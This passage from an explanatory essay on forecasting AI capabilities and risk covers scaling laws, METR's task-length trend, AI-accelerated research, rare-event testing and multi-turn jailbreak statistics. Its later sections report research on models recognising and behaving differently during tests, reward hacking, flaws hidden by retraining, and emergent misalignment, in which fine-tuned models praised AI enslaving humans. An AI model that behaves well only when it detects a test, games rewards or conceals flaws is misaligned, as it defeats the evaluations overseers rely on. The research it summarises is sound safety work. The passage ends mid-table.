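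Cheap tests are also less useful when a system will be used in conditions that differ from those of the test. *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* argues that companies have a huge financial incentive to build AI that could run innovative businesses alone for years, in a world that may change a great deal. No safe test can reproduce those conditions, so developers would need to understand the system well enough to extrapolate. Its author doubts that this kind of AI will be a language model, so the argument is less relevant to chatbots.

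### Systems that respond to being tested

AI is also harder to assess than a machine because a model, unlike an aircraft wing, might behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have seen some deception in leading models. They call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can look for deception by examining a model's internal workings and using other AI systems.

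*Giving AIs safe motivations* explains why it is difficult to test whether an AI would turn against people if it had a real chance to succeed. Developers can't safely give it that chance, so they have to infer the answer from its other behaviour or its internal workings. The essay still presents experiments on behaviour as fairly promising, especially if AI systems do much of the work.

Tests can also become less reliable when developers use them to decide what to change. Suppose a test catches 90 out of 100 flawed models. If the developers discard those 90, the other 10 get through. If they instead retrain the 90 until they pass, and half the time this hides the flaw without removing it, 55 flawed models get through. An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog accepts that repeatedly reusing the same tests creates this kind of pressure. It still favours trial and error with about half a dozen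 safeguards, on the grounds that a model probably could not defeat all of them at once. That argument depends on the safeguards not sharing a weakness.

A flaw in a reactor design affects every plant of that type, but each plant takes years to build. A company can run 100,000 copies of an AI model soon after training it, so all of them can be running with the same flaw before anyone finds it.

### What an analogy is evidence for

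An analogy is a reason to look for a mechanism. The comparison with reactors is a reason to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, and whether each gain leads to a larger one. The comparison with space probes is a reason to list the conditions of use that no test has covered, and the comparison with computer security is a reason to check whether models behave differently when they detect a test. Any of these investigations could reveal a serious danger or very little.

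The analogy cannot show how large the effect will be. Castle Bravo's designers underestimated the lithium-7 reaction, but according to Bates and Chadwick, it added little to the yield. Physicists of Fermi's generation could not have determined whether k would exceed 1 by comparison with other explosives, so they measured it.

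## Extrapolating AI capabilities

A language model's average prediction error falls steadily as developers use more computing power (compute) for training, and the length of the tasks that models can complete has doubled at fairly regular intervals since 2019. Forecasters extend these trends to estimate what future models will be able to do. Their forecasts can fail if the trend changes, or if the measured quantity is only loosely related to the ability that matters.

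### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. A scaling law relates this loss to the compute, data or model size used in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss followed a power law in the compute, C:

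loss = constant × C^(−0.05)

Loss plotted against compute is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

The line has to flatten eventually, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model would have some loss. Researchers therefore often add a floor, E:

loss = E + constant × C^(−a)

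The floor is hard to estimate from early results. Suppose the loss starts at 1.00 and falls by 10 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute, so the next two readings are 0.90 and 0.81. If there is a floor of 0.5, and the part of the loss above it falls by 20 per cent each time, the readings are 0.90 and 0.82. Noise could easily hide the difference. But reaching a loss of 0.66 then takes three more tenfold increases with the floor and only two without it, so the floor makes the compute needed ten times as large.

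Better training methods also achieve a lower loss with the same compute. A method that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss helps a developer as much as doubling the compute would. A forecast based on compute alone misses this part of the improvement.

### Smooth error and abrupt ability

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss does not show what the model will be able to do. The loss is an average over many small predictions, while a useful task often requires many steps to all go right. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of 50 steps succeeds with probability p^50. Raising p from 90 to 99 per cent therefore raises the chance of completing the task from about 0.5 per cent to about 60 per cent.

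Suppose that each new model makes half as many errors per step as the one before:

| Errors per step | Success on a 50-step task | Task length with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 5% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 2.5% | 28% | 27 steps |
| 1.25% | 53% | 55 steps |
| 0.625% | 73% | 111 steps |

The per-step error rate falls in a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but the score on the 50-step task stays near zero and then rises quickly. A small mistake in predicting reliability also becomes a large one in predicting success. If a forecaster expects 99 per cent reliability per step and the actual figure is 98, the task will succeed 36 per cent of the time instead of 60.

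The steps in a real task are not independent. A model that notices its mistakes can correct them, which makes long tasks easier than the formula suggests. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models were more likely to make errors when the text they were working from contained their earlier errors, which makes long tasks harder.

Researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero on one set of arithmetic problems, while versions at or above that size did much better.

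Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. An exact-match score gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit, arithmetic performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, they found that small models scored slightly above chance. More than 92 per cent of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

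The reply explains the shape of the curve, but many real tasks are all-or-nothing too. For example, a program with one wrong line may not run. Giving partial credit provides forecasters with a quantity that changes steadily, as measuring the damping did on the Millennium Bridge. But they still have to know beforehand which quantity to measure and at what value the task becomes possible.

Later work suggests that this is often hard. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data on how scores on particular tasks change with scale. Only 39 per cent of cases followed a predictable trend, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that skills in mathematics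 and cybersecurity would appear at the losses where they did.

### The task-length trend

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their abilities on a scale with no maximum score. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed at a given rate. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. METR bases its estimates on more than a hundred software tasks.

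If models make errors at a constant rate per step, and that rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at regular intervals, as in the last column of the table above. METR found roughly this pattern. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the doubling time since 2019 at seven months, possibly shortening to four months in 2024.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the horizon's doubling time had shortened from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The difference looks small on a logarithmic chart, but over two years a horizon that doubles every 210 days grows 11-fold, while one that doubles every 135 days grows 42-fold.

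METR published a larger update in November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

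Developers can train a model on thousands of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. A steady trend in coding is therefore weak evidence about research judgement, even if the trend is accurate.

The horizon also depends on the success rate required. By April 2026 the best 50 per cent horizon was about 16 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. At 80 per cent, the horizon was about 4 hours. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low standard and that there are no data for 95 or 99 per cent. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would imply 5 hours at 80 per cent, 71 minutes at 95 per cent and 14 minutes at 99 per cent. But on the same assumption, all these horizons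 double together, so requiring higher reliability delays when AI reaches a given task length without changing the trend.

The sharpest criticism concerns the tasks. METR acknowledges that its original tasks rarely punish mistakes or limit resources, and never involve working with other agents. Nathan Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of people. When METR re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks in January 2026, most results fell within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026). This shows the measurement is repeatable, but not that it applies to ordinary work.

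*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, compares the trend with records of real work inside AI companies. At 80 per cent success, models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. Some of this gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Employees may also give an AI vague or impossible tasks, and Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for this.

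The gap between AI's performance on the benchmark and on real work matters less than any difference in how fast the two improve. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both double every four months, performance on real work is about 20 months behind. Naam says it is also improving much more slowly. If so, the gap will keep growing and the benchmark trend will be a poor guide to when AI can do most research. His evidence for the slower improvement covers June to October 2026 at one company, a short period for judging an exponential trend.

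### How forecasts fared

Most forecasts underestimated recent AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a forecast that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

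| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
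| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had expected 97 per cent on FrontierMath in 2030, a higher forecast than most. The last forecast in the table is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. Todd gave only a 7 per cent chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

Several of these misses have the same cause, so they are not independent evidence. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier rate. Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the two, so several were too low when the faster trend continued. Not every forecast underestimated the change. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. In early 2025, Greenblatt saw fairly strong arguments for an eight-hour horizon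 by that August, but progress was slower.

The scenario *AI 2027* (2025), which described a very fast path to superintelligence, came closer than most forecasts. Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace. It still underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

### Straight lines and exponential curves

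Some forecasts fail because people extrapolate exponential growth as a straight line. Suppose that the longest tasks an AI model can complete take 2 hours in April and 4 hours in August, and that this length doubles every four months. A straight line through these two points predicts 12 hours after another 16 months, but doubling every four months gives 64 hours.

A forecaster can also choose the right kind of curve and give it the wrong slope. If the horizon was 4 hours in August, a forecaster using the older doubling time of seven months would predict about 20 hours. This is better than 12 hours, but less than a third of 64. Collecting more data on the old trend would not help, because the slope has changed.

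Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* had the right form for a forecast. Cotra estimated how much compute training an AI to match humans in general would take, and how quickly the usable amount was growing. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with predicting that compute would drive progress, but considers its main date, in the 2050s, about twenty years too late. It is too early to check that date, but the method is very sensitive to the growth rate. If the target requires a million times more effective compute, reaching it takes 12.6 years at threefold annual growth and 6 years at tenfold.

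A logarithmic chart can also hide a change of slope. The combined revenue of leading AI companies looks like a straight line in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026), but it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. Progress in AI capabilities could speed up in the same way if a fast-growing source of it, such as research done by AI, is still too small to show in the total.

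Test scores need yet another curve, because they cannot exceed 100 per cent. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can be as big a step as one from 10 to 20. Near the top, the error rate is more informative than the score. Going from 40 to 94 per cent on FrontierMath meant cutting the share of unsolved problems tenfold, from 60 to 6 per cent.

Extrapolating linearly from scores on old tests can suggest a slowdown in AI progress that isn't happening. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent, GPT-4o 88.7 and GPT-4.1 90.2. The gains are small because the scores are close to the test's practical limit. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 per cent without cheating.

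### The Mythos jump

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" METR's task-length graph, because it could solve nearly all the tasks used to make the graph. Marcus replies that this is true only at a 50 per cent success rate, and that models still have plenty of room to improve at 80 per cent.

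Marcus says that Mythos was not far off the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Mythos could still have made a leap in hacking, because a broad average dilutes a jump in one skill. If an index gives equal weight to 20 skills and one of them moves seven months ahead of its trend, the average moves ahead by only about ten days. If that skill is hacking, someone preparing defences has seven months less than they would expect from the trend, with little sign of it in the index.

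One model cannot show whether a jump in capabilities is a single step or the start of faster progress. After a single step, later models keep the same lead over the old trend, whereas if the rate of progress has doubled, the lead grows by a month every month. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos. But he argues that progress continued at the faster pace in the later models Anthropic has kept internal, which rules out a single step.

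### AI that speeds up AI research

The internal models come from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from August to October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that estimate is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

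AI mostly works as an assistant at Anthropic. According to the company's own figures, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude leads 26 per cent of the AI research and development and takes part in more than 90 per cent of it.

Staff using the best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight, as people had answered informal polls with little effort. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing. But even an accurate 12 need not contradict 1.9. Suppose that AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Then

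overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when only part of the work gets faster. If AI does half the work 12 times faster, the whole goes only 1.85 times faster, and even if that half took no time, the speed-up would be 2. This is the basic argument for bottlenecks, since the work that AI cannot speed up takes most of the remaining time. The same formula also shows why progress could accelerate suddenly. If AI's share of the work rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the overall speed-up rises from 1.85 to 5.7, even though the AI is no faster at any one task.

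Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on a multiplier, as in a chain reaction. Let the first doubling of AI capability take four months, and let each later doubling take q times as long as the one before. If q is below 1, the sum used above for cascading failures shows that any number of doublings takes less than 4/(1 − q) months:

| q | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | All further doublings fit within 20 months |
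| 0.9 | All further doublings fit within 40 months |
| 1 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.1 | Each doubling takes longer than the last |

Some physical limit would stop the process before the doublings became infinitely fast, so the first two rows describe an explosion only up to that limit. Better AI speeds up research, which lowers q, but the remaining discoveries get harder, which raises it. Early data can hardly determine q, because the first three doublings take 10.8 months if q is 0.9 and 12 months if it is 1, a much smaller difference than the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

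Experiments are the most plausible bottleneck, because researchers with better ideas must still test them on a limited supply of computers. Pachocki accepts that deep learning relies on experimentation more than mathematics does. But he points out that deep learning researchers have overlooked simple insights for years, and thinks AI could find many of them as early as 2027. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But its view of these obstacles had changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

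The acceleration has other possible explanations. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the change. This doesn't directly contradict METR, since a company can pay for more staff and experiments without its training runs growing faster. OpenAI attributes its acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

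Outsiders cannot resolve this from the published report because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes would show other developers how to go faster.

Faster progress also doesn't directly imply a particular probability of disaster. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research, and considers the risk of an AI takeover very high. But he says any figure for that risk is a subjective opinion, because nobody has a quantitative model or a comparable set of past cases to calculate it from.

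### Perplexity as a yardstick

If AI is speeding up its own development, counting compute or staff becomes a worse way to track it. Pachocki proposes that developers track perplexity instead, and agree not to go below certain values until they can monitor their models better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. OpenAI published these figures, measured on its own internal code:

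| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What the models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason usefully in steps |
| 0.76 | 47% | Produce major new results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 (not yet reached) | 50% | Unknown |

The middle column is e raised to minus the log-perplexity. Small differences in it compound over many tokens, just as they do over the steps of a task. Over 100 tokens, a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 gives the correct text about 10 billion times the probability that a model with a log-perplexity of 0.99 does.

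Comparing log-perplexities between companies' models is difficult because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 25. If one divides it into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 1.25. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the passage would remove this difference, but not the effect of testing on different data. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft avoided both problems by using OpenAI's data and tokens, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 model.

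The measure also misses everything developers do after the initial training on text. Thezvi reads OpenAI's chart as showing that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time OpenAI's models learned to reason at length, mostly through further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. A regulator watching only perplexity would have seen almost no progress. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and also acknowledges that nobody knows how close the loss is to its floor. Near the floor, a small drop in perplexity could accompany a large gain in ability.

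A limit on perplexity alone could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could make models more capable without lowering their perplexity. Thezvi notes that Anthropic has said it prefers to test what models can do. But Pachocki warns that developers may not yet be testing for the abilities that appear next.

Google DeepMind researchers, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, add that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate. Perplexity is still useful for comparing successive models from one company, since a sudden fall would signal a change before anyone knew which new abilities to test for. A fixed limit is harder to justify because OpenAI learned what its models could do at 0.76 only after training one, and Pachocki says he does not know what will appear at 0.70.

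## From AI test results to behaviour in use

Once a model exists, its developer can test its behaviour instead of forecasting it from trends. But users will have far more conversations with the model than the developer can test. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in a million, 10,000 test conversations have a 1 per cent chance of showing it, while 100 million conversations with users will contain about 100 cases. By the rule of three, 10,000 tests with no harmful behaviour are compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 cases in 100 million conversations.

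A tester needs about 3 million conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour at least once. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers even rarer outputs, down to one in a billion, and says it is infeasible to find them by running the model many times. Repeating the same tests also doesn't help if users do things that the tests never included.

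### Forecasting from the worst test results

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from each test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. They call the chance of the dangerous answer the question's elicitation probability, p. A tester can estimate p by asking the question many times. If the dangerous answer is one specific sentence, the tester can also calculate p from the probabilities the model gives to each token. The tester can then see which questions came closest to producing a dangerous answer, even if none did during the test.

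Much of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest p, so the forecast uses only those. Jones and colleagues first convert p into a score that rises with it:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They then assume that, among the highest scores, the share of questions above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises. If so, the highest score to expect among n questions grows in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

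highest score ≈ A + B ln n

They find A and B by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test, and extend the line to the number of questions expected in use. In terms of p, this means that −ln p for the worst question is proportional to n^(−B), which is a power law. Suppose that −ln p halves with each tenfold increase in the number of questions:

| Questions | −ln p for the worst question | p for the worst question |
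|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 3 |

A developer who asked 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly see no dangerous answer. But a set of 100,000 questions would include one that produced a dangerous answer one time in seven.

Extreme value theory gives some support for the straight line. For many kinds of random quantity, the distribution of the largest values in big samples tends towards one of three shapes. If that shape is the Gumbel distribution, the line is straight at the extreme. But the theory does not guarantee that elicitation probabilities follow the Gumbel shape, or that a test of 1,000 questions is large enough to reach the straight part of the line.

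To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They calculated the chance that each of two Claude models, and the base versions of both, would reply to each question with a particular harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the questions to forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent when they used 900 questions to forecast the highest chance among 90,000.

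Typical questions are a poor guide to the worst ones. The paper also tested a bell curve fitted to all the scores, instead of a line fitted to the top ten. The bell curve underestimated the worst question 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the line. In forecasts of how many questions would pass a danger level that no test question had reached, the bell curve was off by an average factor of 2,000 to 11,000, and the line by a factor of six or seven.

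Some of the line's forecasts were far off too. For the worst question, they were off by a factor of about 50 on average. If 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. But the average difference between predicted and actual probability was below 0.02, so in many of the big misses both probabilities were probably tiny.

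In a second experiment, which involved no attackers, Jones and colleagues gave a Claude model 100,000 standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 in the cases a developer most needs to forecast, where no tested instruction had yet made the bad choice the more likely one.

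In all these experiments, the test questions and the later questions came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ, as they will if attackers adapt to the model or people find new uses for it. Suppose one user question in 100,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model comply half the time. A test of 1,000 questions has a 1 per cent chance of including the phrase. Without it, the ten highest scores do not reflect the danger, so the line does not account for it either. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, while widely used models answer billions a day.

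### Conversations and repeated attempts

Many safety tests use a single prompt, but people usually exchange several messages with a model. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommends testing whole conversations. Business Standard describes one of its examples, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation shows that the user intends to target vulnerable people. In Anthropic's tests, a second model plays the user and reacts to the answers, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

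The technology company Cisco measured the difference on 15 models from five companies. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The last column below is a rough calculation of the success rate if an attacker made 4.8 unrelated single attempts, which was the average number of prompts in a conversation:

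| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | 4.8 unrelated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% | 86% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 99% |

For Claude and Grok, the higher success rate in conversations is about what an attacker would achieve by trying again. For GPT-5.4, the rate is twice what trying again would achieve, which suggests the earlier turns made the later ones more effective. Nova Micro resisted attacks in conversations much better than single-prompt attacks. The two sets of attacks may have differed in strength, so the calculation can't separate these effects cleanly.

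The single-prompt scores also do not correctly rank the models' resistance to persistent attackers, since GPT-5.4 did better than Claude on single prompts but worse in conversations. A result for one configuration of a model may not apply to another. When Cisco turned on Grok's reasoning mode, the attack success rate in conversations fell from 88 to 43 per cent.

Models become less dependable in long conversations even when nobody is attacking them. *ICLR 2026 Outstanding Paper*, by finisky, summarises experiments in which Microsoft and Salesforce researchers took tasks that fit in one prompt and spread the instructions over several. The performance of 15 models fell by 39 per cent on average. Their best-case performance fell by only about 15 per cent, but the gap between their good and bad runs more than doubled.

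*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the reliability of 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

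Four independent tries at 97 per cent each would all succeed 89 per cent of the time, so repetition alone would produce most of the drop if errors were scattered at random. If the errors had all fallen on the same few questions, the stricter score would have stayed near 97 per cent. The five models also got every group of related questions right at least once, so users cannot protect themselves by avoiding a fixed list of tasks. The models would probably score higher on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

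A score can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Anthropic points out that a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, yet fail someone in a crisis who needs support. Batalis (2026) notes in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that a model that can find errors deliberately added to a published biology protocol may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed. Batalis argues that people need further evidence before concluding that a model can give such help, but doesn't consider the tests themselves flawed.

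### Emergent misalignment

Developers usually test for one kind of misbehaviour at a time, as if each were separate from the others. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that casts doubt on this assumption. The researchers, who first reported the effect in February 2025, fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the training data contained a security flaw and no warning about it.

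After the training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new coding tasks. It also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to code, saying that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology and giving harmful advice in reply to innocent questions. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On a chosen set of questions, 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none before the training.

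In control experiments, training a model on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training it to comply with harmful requests. The same insecure code also did not have this effect when the user in the training data had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than the code itself.

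Other researchers have produced the effect with different models and training data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites later work in which the effect followed from reward hacking, where a model learns to score highly by cheating. In one of those studies, the effect appeared in a company's real training process.

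The different kinds of misbehaviour seem to have a common cause inside the model. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that traced them to a single direction in the model's internal activity. When researchers shifted a normal model's activity in that direction, up to half its answers became misaligned, and when they removed the direction from a misaligned model, the misalignment disappeared. Multiplying the chances of bad code, bad advice and deception as if they were unrelated would therefore be the same mistake as treating two pumps in the same basement as independent.

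The change can be gradual or sudden, depending on what the researchers varied. Betley and colleagues tested a model from Alibaba's Qwen family every ten steps during training. For about 40 steps, models learning secure and insecure code changed in similar ways. After that, the models learning insecure code became steadily more likely to choose misaligned answers. Their coding had begun to differ earlier, and the difference kept growing, so a developer would have had no obvious point at which to stop training and keep only the coding behaviour.

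The effect also grows with the model's general ability. It was nearly absent in weaker models but occurred at a rate of about 20 per cent in GPT-4o and 50 per cent in the newer GPT-4.1. A developer who had tested only weaker models would have had little reason to expect it.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, varied the share of insecure code in the training data and filled the rest with examples of good behaviour. On the standard questions, less than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code. When they added an instruction to answer the same questions as Python code, a format that resembled the training data, 25 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

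With only 20 per cent insecure code, the rate under that instruction was still 22 per cent. If the rate had been proportional to the share of insecure code, it would have been below 6 per cent. The average rate rose smoothly with the share of insecure code, but on some questions misalignment appeared abruptly above a certain share, and on others it peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. Repeated training runs showed that these patterns were not just noise.

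Further training can hide the problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. These models could pass the standard test and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code.

The trigger need not be technical. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

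Suppose one conversation in 200 contains such a trigger and the model misbehaves in 20 per cent of those. It would then misbehave in 1 in 1,000 conversations overall, or 100,000 in 100 million. A test of only ordinary questions would find none of these cases, however many questions it included.

Companies do not normally train models on thousands of deliberately flawed answers, and Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial. They also found that adding good examples reduced misalignment even when the trigger was present. But real training data can contain a few bad examples among many good ones, and the standard test showed no sign of misalignment in models trained on such mixtures. Filtering the data may not prevent misalignment either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers,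 and researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining numbers could still make another model misaligned.

### Models that recognise tests

A test can itself act as a trigger, if a model behaves well because it recognises that someone is testing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how easily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real conversations. They used three measures:

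| Measure | In tests | In real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that someone is testing its alignment | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
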